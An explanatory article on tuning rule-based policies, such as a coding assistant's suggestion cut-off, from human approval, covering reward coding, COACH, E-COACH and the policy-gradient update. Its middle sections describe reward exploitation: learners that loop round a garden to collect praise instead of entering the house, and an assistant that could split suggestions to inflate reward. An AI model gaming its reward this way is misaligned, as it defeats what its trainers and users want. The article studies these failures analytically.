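# Tuning rule-based decision policies from human approval: reward feedback, policy gradients and overfitting

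## Rules with adjustable settings and the approval that tunes them

A rule-based decision policy is an explicit rule for choosing an action, with a few adjustable numbers in it. For example, an email filter might move a message to the junk folder when its spam score passes 5, where 5 is the adjustable number. Tuning such a policy from human approval means showing people its decisions, recording whether they approve, and using a learning method to adjust the numbers so that people approve more often. These methods come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for each, and changes its behaviour to score higher.

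In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) define a policy as a function that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. This definition covers both a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers and a short written rule. A policy's adjustable numbers are its settings, which the technical literature calls parameters.

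### A coding assistant with one cut-off

A coding assistant, for example, might propose the next few lines of code in grey text while a programmer types. It computes a confidence value x between 0 and 1 for each candidate suggestion. Its rule is to show the suggestion if x is at least a cut-off c, and otherwise to show nothing. The cut-off is the only setting the learning method will change.

The program holds back some suggestions, although showing them all would be simpler, because unwanted ones distract people. Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds (2026), in *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions*, describe work on GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, and call the effects uneven: a correct suggestion saves effort, while an unnecessary one interrupts programmers and makes them less likely to trust the next. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline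 Text Autocomplete*, timed nine people and found that looking at a suggestion delayed them by about 10 milliseconds when it matched what they meant to type and 50 when it did not. Those delays are small, but they don't measure annoyance. A very high cut-off withholds useful help. A good value of c lies in between, and nobody knows it in advance, partly because x is only the program's own score. A confidence of 0.6 need not mean that programmers accept 60% of such suggestions.

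The rule as stated is a hard rule: the same x always produces the same action. A soft rule instead acts with a probability that changes smoothly with its settings. The soft version of the example is

probability of showing = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − c)))

where k, the steepness, is 10 throughout. When x equals c the probability is exactly one half. It climbs towards 1 above the cut-off and falls towards 0 below it. This is what happens when c drops from 0.5 to 0.4:

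| Confidence x | Hard rule, c = 0.5 | Hard rule, c = 0.4 | Soft rule, c = 0.5 | Soft rule, c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | hide | hide | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 0.45 | hide | show | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 0.60 | show | show | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 0.80 | show | show | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Under the hard rule, moving the cut-off c changes the decision only for suggestions whose confidence lies between the old and new values. A very small change in c usually alters no logged decision, so a learning method has no gradient to follow. Under the soft rule, the same change slightly shifts the probability of showing each suggestion. The soft rule also shows some suggestions below the cut-off, so it gathers responses to suggestions that the hard rule would always hide. However, it occasionally makes an odd decision. At c = 0.5, the assistant still shows about one in eight of the suggestions whose confidence is 0.3.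 Raising k makes such decisions rarer and brings the soft rule closer to the hard one.

An approval signal is a person's yes or no to a decision. People can give it directly, by clicking a rating, or indirectly, through their actions. In VS Code, according to its documentation, Tab accepts a suggestion and Escape dismisses it. Many refusals are less explicit. In the Copilot logs that Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) studied in *When to Show a Suggestion*, continuing to type counted as a rejection.

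The learning method converts that signal into a number called the reward, for instance 0.75 for an acceptance, −0.25 for a rejection and 0 when the assistant shows nothing. A policy's expected reward is its average reward over very many decisions. Suppose programmers accept a certain kind of suggestion 40% of the time. Showing it earns 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 on average. A soft rule that shows it with probability 0.73 earns about 0.11, since hiding it earns nothing. Averaging this over all the situations that come up gives the rule's expected reward at its current cut-off, c. Tuning aims to find the c that maximizes expected reward, which can't be calculated directly because the acceptance rate is unknown and only individual acceptances and rejections are available.

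### Copilot's filter of 2022

GitHub Copilot once used a rule much like this one. In 2022 the programmer Thakkar took apart the extension that connects Copilot to the editor and reported in *copilot internals* that it computed a "contextual filter score" before asking the language model for a suggestion. The score appeared to come from a logistic regression on 11 features. A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through the same S-shaped curve as the soft rule above to get a number between 0 and 1. The features included the programming language, the programmer's response to the previous suggestion, the time since then, and the last character before the cursor. If the score fell below a default of 15%, the extension did not send the request, so the filter prevented suggestions from being generated rather than hiding them afterward.

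In the running example's terms, the score is x and the 15% threshold is c, applied as a hard rule. The weights were settings too, and anyone could read them in the extension's code. A closing parenthesis before the cursor had a weight of −0.999 and an opening one +0.932, which makes sense because a programmer who has just opened a parenthesis is about to write something. If the weights add up in the usual way, a situation that scores exactly 15% after a closing parenthesis would score about 55% after an opening one, other things equal.

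In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, which describes a rival editor's suggestion model, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain note that the filter's training signal is unknown, but guess that the filter learned to predict the chance of acceptance. Their guess looks sound, because Mozannar and colleagues had built a method that predicts acceptance from logs of accepted and rejected suggestions, and they report that GitHub put a minimal version of it into Copilot after seeing their work. GitHub (2023) described a lightweight model inside the extension that used, for example, the response to the last suggestion, and credited it with a 4.5% reduction in unwanted suggestions. GitHub's later *Smarter, more efficient coding* reported a more elaborate filter and a 6% relative rise in the acceptance rate, which would take a rate of 20% to 21.2%. Both gains are modest, and both figures come from GitHub itself.

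The filter is no longer in use. VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025) announced that the old Copilot extension would leave the marketplace by early 2026 and that its functions would move to another extension. VS Code's *Technical report on the unified GitHub Copilot inline suggestions model* (2026) describes a single model, trained by supervised learning and then reinforcement learning, that has replaced three earlier ones. The old filter is still a useful illustration because it is small enough to understand completely.

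### The loop

Tuning by approval repeats the same few steps:

1. The programmer pauses, and the assistant has a suggestion with confidence 0.6.
2. At c = 0.5 the soft rule gives a 73% chance of showing it. The program draws a random number and, this time, shows it.
3. The programmer presses Tab, or types on.
4. The program records the response as a reward, along with x and the probability it used.
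5. After a batch of such records, the learning method moves c a little in the direction that the rewards favour.
6. The assistant runs with the new c, and the next batch begins.

Cursor, the editor that Jackson and colleagues work on, runs this loop on a suggestion model that handles over 400 million requests a day. Releasing a new version and collecting the responses for the next step takes the company 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the number of occasions for a suggestion stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before while seeing about a fifth fewer. The policy here is a large neural network, so the result is evidence that the loop works, but not that it can tune a short rule.

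The rule in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) is a closer match in size, with one adjustable setting, the delay before a suggestion appears. Each minute the program computes the share of recent suggestions the developer accepted, passes it through an S-shaped curve (also with a steepness of 10), and shortens the delay if the share is high or lengthens it if the share is low. While the developer is writing new code, the delay stays between 0.8 and 1.4 seconds, and it changes by at most 0.1 seconds at a time. With nine developers, acceptance was 4.9% with no delay, 15.4% with fixed delays and 18.6% with the adaptive rule, so most of the gain came from delays the researchers had set by hand. The increase from fixed to adaptive delays is barely significant (p = 0.045) on a test that treats suggestions to the same person as independent, and the three phases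 ran one after another, so the developers may have changed in the meantime. The method also differs, because the program responds to approval with a formula fixed in advance instead of working out from rewards which way to move the delay.

### Other ways to arrive at a setting

Choosing c by hand is a strong alternative. Chitnis and colleagues report that autocomplete systems generally use a fixed confidence threshold, and in simulations, they found no evidence that reinforcement learning improved typing speed over such a threshold. Their simulated user accepted every correct suggestion and never made a typing error, which left little for a learning method to learn, and they recommend that further work use more realistic behaviour. A single hand-set value works less well when people differ. Steenhoek and Abdullaev (2026), in *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness*,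 report that some developers wanted fewer suggestions and others wanted more, so no single default could satisfy everyone. Copilot therefore let each user choose low, medium or high eagerness. Users still choose this setting by hand, though a large trained model carries it out.

Another approach is to train the policy to copy examples of people doing the task. This is a problem for the decision to show or hide, because examples of good edits contain little about when to do nothing. In its 2025 account of training Copilot's edit suggestions, GitHub says that learning from examples can teach a model what a good suggestion is but cannot explicitly teach it what makes one bad. Duvvur and colleagues met the same problem when their model, trained on records of developers moving through files, proposed jumps too often. Adding more examples of not jumping helped. A later training stage rewarded predictions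 that matched where the developer's cursor went and penalised unnecessary jumps, which reduced rejections further.

Approval is also used to train chatbots, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People's judgements first train a separate reward model to predict what they would approve of, and the large language model then trains against those predictions. The loop above uses people's approval directly as the reward, which avoids the reward model's mistakes but means that every update has to wait for real people to respond. Mozannar and colleagues draw a similar contrast for their own method, which leaves the language model unchanged and uses programmers' responses only to decide what to display. It combines acceptance predictors with three thresholds. Using logs from 535 programmers who were shown 168,807 suggestions, they calculated that the method could have hidden about a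 quarter of the suggestions, and that programmers had rejected 94.7% of those.

### Why tune a simple rule, and what makes it hard

People can inspect a short rule. Thakkar, an outsider, could see that Copilot's filter gave PHP a higher weight than Python and ask why, although the weights did not show what signal had produced them. A short rule can also carry guarantees. In Al Awad and colleagues' system, the delay cannot leave its bounds, whatever the developers do.

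Approval suits such rules because people can often judge a decision they could not have specified. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a sports coach, who cannot perform at the athlete's level but can still give useful comments. Few programmers could say whether the cut-off should be 0.15 or 0.25, but most can tell when a suggestion is a nuisance at the moment it appears.

A rule with adjustable settings has few numbers to learn, so a modest amount of feedback may be enough to set them. But a cut-off can only withhold a bad suggestion, not improve it. Jackson and colleagues called a filter like Copilot's viable but chose not to use one because they preferred a model that would not produce bad suggestions in the first place.

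Even with a single setting, the responses are hard to learn from, because a programmer may reject a suggestion either because it is bad or because they are thinking about something else. Mozannar and colleagues used data from 21 programmers who afterwards labelled what they had been doing at each moment. They could predict acceptance with 61.9% accuracy from the logs alone, which are all an assistant has in ordinary use, and with 83.6% accuracy when they added the labels.

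Chance also makes the updates noisy. If programmers accept a kind of suggestion 30% of the time, ten showings will produce five or more acceptances about 15% of the time, and one or none about equally often. The learning method might move c in opposite directions after these two results, even though nothing about the suggestions had changed.

More responses would average this out, but a rule that serves one person or a small team may never get enough of them. Cursor's 400 million daily requests are exceptional. Al Awad and colleagues invited 25 developers, and only nine used the assistant enough to supply at least 50 recorded suggestions each. With so few responses, a learning method can easily overfit by choosing a cut-off that fits chance patterns in those approvals and does worse on later ones.

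## What a yes or a no tells the learner

The loop in the previous section turns a programmer's response into a number and treats it as a reward. But a person who approves of an action may instead mean that the action was correct, or that it was better than what the learner usually does. These meanings can require different changes to the policy, so a learning method based on the wrong one may lead to behaviour nobody wanted.

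### Three readings of an approval

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) define the three readings exactly in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*. Let s be the situation, a the action the learner took and f the feedback the person gave.

- Reward: f = R(s, a), the immediate worth of taking a in s. The learner should collect as much of it as possible over time.
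- Label: f = 1 if a is the action the person wants in s, and 0 otherwise. The learner should work out which actions are correct and take them.
- Advantage: f = Q(s, a) − V(s). Q is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes a now and then continues with its current policy. V is the total it can expect if it follows its current policy throughout. The difference measures how much better a is than the learner's usual behaviour.

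Both totals normally discount future rewards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose that, besides showing or hiding a suggestion, the coding assistant can put a small icon in the margin, which the programmer may click. In one kind of situation, the average reward is 0.15 for showing, 0.05 for the icon and 0 for hiding. If the choice doesn't affect later situations, the feedback under each reading is as follows.

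| Action | Reward | Label | Advantage if the assistant nearly always hides | Advantage if it nearly always shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Icon | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| Hide | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.15 |

Showing has the highest number in every column, so it is the best action under every reading, but the readings differ on the icon. Read as a reward, feedback on the icon is always slightly positive. Read as a label, it always marks the icon as wrong. Read as an advantage, it is positive while the assistant hides everything and negative once the assistant has learned to show.

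Advantage feedback also gets weaker as the learner improves. If the assistant can only show or hide a suggestion, the advantage of showing is 0.15 × (1 − the probability of showing). That is 0.075 when the assistant shows half the time and less than 0.01 when it shows 95% of the time, even though the suggestions are as good as before.

### Praise around a loop

Rewards and labels can lead to very different behaviour when an action affects which situation comes next. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, designed a task to find out whether people give rewards or labels. Thirty-nine people recruited online trained virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. The dogs had to walk from the bottom left corner up the left side and along the top to a house at the top right, and stay out of a garden on the other four tiles.

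Each participant watched 24 different dogs take one step each, covering every possible step on the grid. After each step, they responded on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

The researchers then added up each person's responses along a six-step loop: up, up, right, down into the garden, down again, and left, back to the start. Someone who labels actions would praise four of these steps, three along the path and one out of the garden, and scold the other two. If praise counts as 0.5 and scolding as −0.5, each lap totals +1.0. A learner that treats these responses as reward, and gives enough weight to future reward, can collect more by repeating the loop forever than by entering the house.

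Of the 39 participants, 36 gave net praise around the loop, and the average total was +1.20. About nine in ten said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no response at all, so participants did not seem to think the scoldings would deter a dog. Only one person's feedback resembled what a reward-maximising learner would need.

This is stronger evidence against the reward reading than for the label reading. When Ho and colleagues grouped the participants by their responses, 17 praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the label reading predicts. Another 17 praised any step that kept the dog on the path, even one that took it away from the house. A reward-maximiser could exploit this second pattern by walking back and forth along the path.

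A second experiment tested whether people would stop praising the loop if they trained a single dog and saw it improve. Over eight "game days", 37 people trained a dog that the researchers had scripted to improve, walk the route perfectly on days six and seven, and go round the loop on day eight. This time 24 of the 37 gave net praise for the loop, with an average total of +0.67. Praise for correct steps had declined over the days but stayed positive.

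A longer paper, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* by Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), reports these results and several new experiments. In one, 41 people trained a dog that performed perfectly for seven days before it went round the loop. The average total was then +0.19, not clearly different from zero. So people slowly withdraw some of their praise once a learner has mastered a task.

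In another experiment, the researchers changed the labels on the scale, since a biscuit might seem more like a reward and "good dog" more like a comment. Forty people used only physical responses, such as a shock or a rub, and 40 used only scolding and praise. The labels made almost no difference, with 36 people in one group and 35 in the other producing at least one loop.

The most direct test came from three studies, each with 180 people, using learners that actually responded to feedback. The studies compared four programs that maximised reward with two that treated feedback as labels. The two label-based programs started with a probability for every policy the person might be trying to teach. After each piece of feedback, they raised the probability of the policies that made that feedback likely, then chose the action most likely to be correct.

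People taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but they could reliably teach the whole task only to the label-reading programs, because the reward-maximisers tended to stay outside the house collecting praise. In simulations, the reward-maximisers did learn the task from a teacher that gave a large reward only at the house and punished wrong moves. But people did not praise a learner less when it exploited their praise. In the first of the three studies, they gave somewhat more praise to the programs that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it. When the third study replaced the dog with a virtual child, the label-reading programs were again easier to teach.

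Treating feedback as reward doesn't always fail, though. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had 18 people train a simulated robot to bake a cake. The robot used an ordinary reward-maximising method, and 17 of the 18 people succeeded. The method counted a reward one step away as three-quarters of an immediate one, which makes long loops less attractive. The garden task was built to expose loops, so it does not show how often they arise in other tasks.

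### The same step, praised and scolded

Neither rewards nor labels depend on how the learner has been behaving. If people are giving either one, they should respond to the same step in the same place in the same way, whether the learner is good or bad. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* with another virtual dog, which had to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green tiles.

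The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. For the first two rounds, a bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them by a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared participants' responses to its first step, which were given on a scale from −50 to 50.

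| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean response to the same step | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the detour when it followed bad behaviour, which it improved on, and to punish it when it followed alright or good behaviour. Responses varied a lot within each group (the standard deviations were between 20 and 25), and the evidence that the mean for the bad group is above zero is modest. The difference between the bad group and each of the other two is clearer (p < 0.01 for both), and this difference is evidence against treating feedback as a fixed reward or label.

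The advantage reading fits better, but not perfectly. An action that the learner always takes has an advantage of zero, because it is the learner's usual behaviour. The detour should therefore have drawn responses near zero from people whose dog had always taken it, and the most negative responses from people whose dog had been good. In fact the alright group gave the lowest mean, although the difference from the good group was not statistically significant. People may be comparing an action with what they want as well as with what they have recently seen. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes feedback in roughly this way, as a judgement of recent behaviour relative to the policy the trainer wants.

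To give advantage feedback, people also need some idea of the learner's current policy, which they can only infer from its actions. They seem to be fairly good at this. In the eight-day experiment by Ho and colleagues, people's ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ability the researchers had programmed. But a dog on nine tiles is easy to follow, and a programmer who sees a few suggestions an hour has much less evidence of the learner's policy.

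Other findings fit none of the three readings. In the baking study, Thomaz and colleagues let people attach feedback to a particular object, and 15 of the 18 participants praised an empty bowl or tray still on the shelf this way. No step of the recipe leaves those objects there, so the praise must have been a hint about what to pick up next. Nearly 70% of all feedback was positive, and most participants praised more than they punished even in the first quarter of training, before the robot was doing well. They also responded more often as training went on, whereas advantage feedback should fade. In interviews, some said they had realised their feedback was working.

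Researchers now generally recognise that human feedback depends on the learner's behaviour. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists dependence on the current policy as a property of feedback, and notes that ratings of a single behaviour tend to depend more on context than comparisons between two behaviours do. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) still makes the simpler assumption that a rating equals the reward of the rated behaviour.

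### COACH and E-COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues responded by designing a learning method around advantage feedback. They called it COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It starts from the policy-gradient update, which the next section derives. That update changes the settings so as to make the action just taken more or less likely, in proportion to the action's advantage. Ordinarily the program has to estimate the advantage from rewards. COACH puts the person's feedback in its place:

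change in settings = α × f × (∇π(s, a) / π(s, a))

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, and α, the learning rate, sets the step size. The symbol ∇ is the direction in which a small change to the settings raises that probability fastest. In the coding assistant, praise for showing a suggestion would lower the cut-off, and praise for hiding one would raise it. When people give less praise because the policy is already good, the updates also shrink, so the policy stays about the same.

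The researchers tried COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. The researchers compared COACH with TAMER, an earlier method that fits a model to people's feedback and picks the action with the highest predicted score. TAMER tended to forget what it had learned. In one constructed case, the trainer taught the robot to stay still with a burst of rewards, then later gave a single reward for staying still. This weaker reward lowered TAMER's estimate for staying still, and the robot moved off. Under COACH, any praise strengthens the action it follows. However, the trainer in these trials was one of the researchers and gave feedback in the way COACH was designed for.

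Arumugam and colleagues extended COACH to neural networks and taught an agent in the game Minecraft to complete tasks from raw images with 10 to 15 minutes of feedback. The update assumes that the policy chooses actions at random according to their probabilities, but their agent always took the most probable action, because random behaviour made it hard for the trainer to tell what the agent had learned. The soft rule in the coding assistant has the same drawback. When it shows a suggestion with confidence 0.3, the programmer cannot tell whether this is the rule's usual behaviour or an unlikely draw.

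COACH assumes advantage feedback, but a designer can't know in advance what a particular person will give. Shah and colleagues therefore asked what happens under each of the three readings. They found a flaw in the original method and proposed a variant, E-COACH, which multiplies the feedback at step t by γ to the power t and credits it to every earlier decision in the same episode. They proved that E-COACH converges under all three readings, for these reasons:

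- If the feedback is reward, the credit that a decision collects adds up, on average, to Q. The method then follows the ordinary policy gradient.
- If the feedback is a label, a policy that is always correct earns 1 + γ + γ² and so on. Any wrong action removes a term from this sum, so the policy with the highest total is the one the person wants.
- If the feedback is an advantage, later advantages average out to zero under the current policy, and each decision keeps only its own.

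The original COACH leaves out the discount factor γ, which amounts to treating it as 1. With reward or label feedback it still converges, but possibly to a worse policy. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a five-state example. From the middle state, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 immediately and then nothing. Left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. At γ = 0.5, left is worth 9 and right is worth 10, but COACH would still go left.

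For reward feedback, the convergence proof shows only that the settings end at a local optimum, where no small change helps, or at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero although some changes would still help. For labels, the proof assumes that the method gets close to the best possible policy, but reaching a local optimum does not guarantee this. All the proofs also require the person to give one kind of feedback consistently, but the experiments with people suggest that people mix several kinds.

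The proof for labels also assumes that approval continues at every step forever. In the garden task, feedback stops when the dog enters the house. With labels of 1 and 0 and γ = 0.9, the correct four-step route earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 3.4. Going round the loop forever earns about 7.0, because four of every six steps are correct. E-COACH adds up future feedback, so it could still learn to loop unless people kept approving after the dog was home. It did well under all three kinds of feedback in simulations on a 10 by 10 grid, but that feedback came from a program rather than people.

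If feedback is read as an advantage, it changes whenever the policy does, which also makes learning harder for methods that estimate the value of each action. Shah and colleagues found that one standard method of this kind coped well in their simulations, but could not prove that it always would. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews methods whose reward signal changes during training and describes the relationship between the speed of these changes and the learner's stability as unresolved.

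### When each decision stands alone

A praise loop requires actions that lead back to an earlier situation. The dog can collect praise again because walking through the garden returns it to the start of the path. With the coding assistant, the programmer pauses again whether or not the program showed the last suggestion. If the decision has no effect on what comes next, future approval adds the same amount to the value of showing a suggestion as to the value of hiding it, so only the immediate response matters.

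Ho and colleagues make the same point about their own method in the 2019 paper. If the task is a single choice, such as which lever to press, an observer cannot tell whether a teacher is using praise as an incentive or as a label. The 2015 paper adds that the two readings also coincide when the learner gives little weight to future feedback. So treating approval as reward is much safer for a rule that only decides whether to show a suggestion than for a robot or a dog.

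A real assistant's decisions affect one another to some degree. Copilot's old filter used the response to the previous suggestion as an input, so each decision slightly changed the next situation. An assistant that also chose the length of its suggestions could inflate its reward by splitting them up. Ten lines accepted together would earn 0.75, while the same ten lines offered and accepted one at a time would earn 7.5. A rule whose only setting is a cut-off cannot do this. Jackson and colleagues say that the reward they actually use for Cursor accounts for a suggestion's size and for the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and show more suggestions.

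A person's response to a suggestion can depend on the ones that came before it, even when the policy makes each decision separately. A programmer who has just dismissed five bad suggestions may dismiss a sixth without reading it, even if it is good. Programmers may therefore accept suggestions with confidence 0.6 less often while the cut-off is 0.2 than after it rises to 0.5, because the lower cut-off lets through more bad suggestions. A learner that uses approvals collected under the old cut-off can then wrongly predict how people would respond under the new one.

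### Turning yes and no into numbers

With the reward reading in place, the designer still has to choose a number for each response. The running example's rewards, 0.75 for an acceptance and −0.25 for a rejection, come from Jackson and colleagues, who use them to explain how a reward can aim at a particular acceptance rate. If programmers accept a kind of suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

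0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive exactly when p, its chance of acceptance, is above 25%. Hiding always earns 0, so a policy that maximises expected reward shows suggestions above that threshold and hides those below it.

The same construction works for any target t between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection gives an average of p − t. For a target of 40%, the rewards are 0.6 and −0.4. More generally, if the reward is A for an acceptance and −B for a rejection, showing has a positive average reward when p is above B / (A + B). Only the ratio of A to B affects this threshold, so rewards of 3 and −1 give the same 25% target as 0.75 and −0.25. However, larger rewards produce larger updates unless the designer reduces the learning rate.

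If an acceptance counts as 1 and everything else as 0, a rejection scores the same as showing nothing. The average reward for showing a suggestion is then p, which is above 0 if the suggestion has any chance of being accepted, so the best policy is to show everything. Giving 0.25 for showing nothing would restore the 25% target, because all three rewards would then be 0.25 higher than in the original coding.

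The choice of numbers has a large effect on the best cut-off. Suppose the assistant meets equal numbers of suggestions at four levels of confidence, and programmers accept 10% of those at 0.30, 20% at 0.45, 40% at 0.60 and 60% at 0.80. For the hard rule, the average totals for one suggestion at each level are:

| Cut-off c | Suggestions shown | Reward with 0.75, −0.25 and 0 | Reward with 1, 0 and 0 | Share of shown suggestions accepted |
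|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.30 | 1.30 | 32.5% |
| 0.40 | 3 | 0.45 | 1.20 | 40% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 60% |

The 25% target gives a cut-off of 0.5, because programmers accept more than a quarter of the suggestions above it and less than a quarter of those below. Rewarding acceptances alone gives the lowest cut-off. Maximising the share of shown suggestions that programmers accept gives the highest cut-off, and the assistant then withholds suggestions that they would have accepted 40% of the time. A rising acceptance rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a policy has improved.

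The example also shows that the best cut-off can differ from the target. Here the program's scores are higher than the acceptance rates, and the learner corrects for that without estimating the acceptance rate at each level. This works only if the acceptance rate rises with confidence, because otherwise no single cut-off can separate the suggestions worth showing from the rest.

The learner should not treat a single rejection as a label marking the decision as wrong. If the target is 25% and users accept a suggestion 40% of the time, showing it is the right decision, even though they reject it 60% of the time. A learner that treated each response as the correct label for whether to show would hide every suggestion with less than a 50% chance of acceptance. The reward coding avoids this because it gives an acceptance three times the weight of a rejection.

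That weight reflects a judgement about how many rejected suggestions one accepted suggestion makes up for, which is three when the target is 25%. In a university lecture on when software should act unprompted, Mutlu traces this approach to Horvitz, who argued in 1999 that a system uncertain about what its user wants should weigh the expected benefits of acting against the expected drawbacks. Horvitz tested the principle in LookOut, an email assistant that decided when to offer help with scheduling meetings.

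The learner can estimate from acceptances and rejections how likely people are to accept a suggestion, but not how many interruptions one acceptance is worth. The designer has to choose that number before tuning starts, or let each user choose it. If the number is wrong, more feedback will bring the cut-off closer to the wrong value.

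## The policy-gradient update and what it requires

Once the designer has chosen the rewards, the learning method has to work out which way to move the cut-off, using individual responses to actions the assistant actually took. Policy-gradient methods use these responses to estimate how expected reward would change if the settings changed slightly. One advantage listed in Peters and Bagnell's *Policy Gradient Methods* is that designers can easily build their knowledge of a task into the form of the policy. The coding assistant is an extreme case, because its designer writes the whole rule and leaves a single number for the learning method to set.

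### Deriving the update for one decision

Take one suggestion with confidence x. Let π(a) be the probability that the soft rule takes action a, which is either showing or hiding, and let R(a) be the average reward for that action. Expected reward, J, is the sum over the two actions of probability times reward:

J(c) = Σ π(a) R(a)

The cut-off changes how often the assistant takes each action. If it doesn't also change how people respond, which may be only roughly true, then R does not depend on c, and the slope of J is

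dJ/dc = Σ (dπ(a)/dc) R(a)

The program cannot calculate this sum, because it doesn't know the average rewards. It also can't estimate the sum by simply averaging the rewards it receives, because the slopes dπ(a)/dc are not probabilities (one of them is negative). A rule of calculus gets round this. The slope of a logarithm equals the slope of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so

dπ(a)/dc = π(a) × d ln π(a)/dc

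Putting this into the previous line gives

dJ/dc = Σ π(a) × R(a) × d ln π(a)/dc

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this step the log-derivative trick. Each term now has the weight π(a), which is how often the assistant takes that action anyway. The program can therefore estimate the sum by running the assistant as usual. It draws an action, observes the reward r, and multiplies r by the slope of the log-probability of the action it took. Then it moves the cut-off a small step in that direction, where α is the learning rate:

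new c = c + α × r × d ln π(a)/dc

A single observed reward has replaced the average reward R(a). One estimate made this way may be far off, but such estimates are correct on average.

In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) named this family of updates REINFORCE. He proved that if all settings share one learning rate, the average update equals that rate times the gradient of expected reward. His version also lets the program subtract a reference value, the baseline, from the reward, which makes the update less noisy. COACH uses the same update, since its term ∇π/π is the gradient of the log-probability.

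### One acceptance and one rejection

For the soft rule, the slope of the log-probability has a short form:

d ln π(a)/dc = −k(y − p)

Here p is the probability of showing the suggestion, and y is 1 if the assistant shows it and 0 if it doesn't. With x = 0.6, c = 0.5 and k = 10, p is 0.731. The slope is then −10 × (1 − 0.731) = −2.69 for showing and 10 × 0.731 = +7.31 for hiding. With a learning rate of 0.01, there are three possible outcomes:

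| What happens | Reward | Slope of log-probability | Reward × slope | New cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant shows, programmer accepts | 0.75 | −2.69 | −2.02 | 0.480 |
| Assistant shows, programmer rejects | −0.25 | −2.69 | +0.67 | 0.507 |
| Assistant hides | 0 | +7.31 | 0 | 0.500 |

After an acceptance, the probability that the assistant will show a suggestion like this one rises from 73.1% to 76.9%. After a rejection, it falls from 73.1% to 71.8%. An acceptance moves the cut-off three times as far as a rejection, which matches the 25% target.

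The average of these updates can be checked against the exact slope of expected reward. If programmers accept 40% of suggestions with confidence 0.6, the average of reward times slope is 0.731 × (0.4 × −2.02 + 0.6 × 0.67), or about −0.29, which matches the slope calculated directly. The direct calculation uses the 40% acceptance rate, but the program's updates don't require it.

Because the rule has only one setting, a response at one level of confidence changes the assistant's behaviour at every other level. The acceptance above also raises the chance of showing a suggestion with confidence 0.45 from 38% to 43%, although nobody has approved a suggestion at that level. Responses to those suggestions move the cut-off back up. In the previous section's example with four levels of confidence, the opposing changes balance at a cut-off of about 0.46.

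The same formula works for a rule with many weights. Williams showed that when a policy adds up weighted features and passes the sum through the S-shaped curve, the slope for each weight is (y − p) times the value of its feature. A soft version of Copilot's old filter could therefore adjust all its weights after each response with one multiplication per weight. The weight of any feature that was zero at the time would not change.

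### When decisions follow one another

In the garden task, each step that the dog took determined where it stood next. In such tasks, changing the settings changes both the actions and the situations in which the policy has to act. The policy gradient theorem of Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, covers this case:

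∇J = Σ d(s) Σ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

The outer sum runs over situations s and the inner sum over actions a. The weight d(s) reflects how often the current policy reaches situation s. Q, the total reward that follows the action, replaces the immediate reward used in the one-step case.

The formula contains no slope of d(s), even though the settings affect which situations come up. Lambert's derivation shows why the program doesn't need one. The probability of a sequence of events is the product of the probability of the starting situation, the policy's probability for each action, and the probability of each next situation. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the terms for the actions contain the settings, so all the other terms have a slope of zero. The program therefore does not have to model how programmers move through their code, as long as it can observe what happens.

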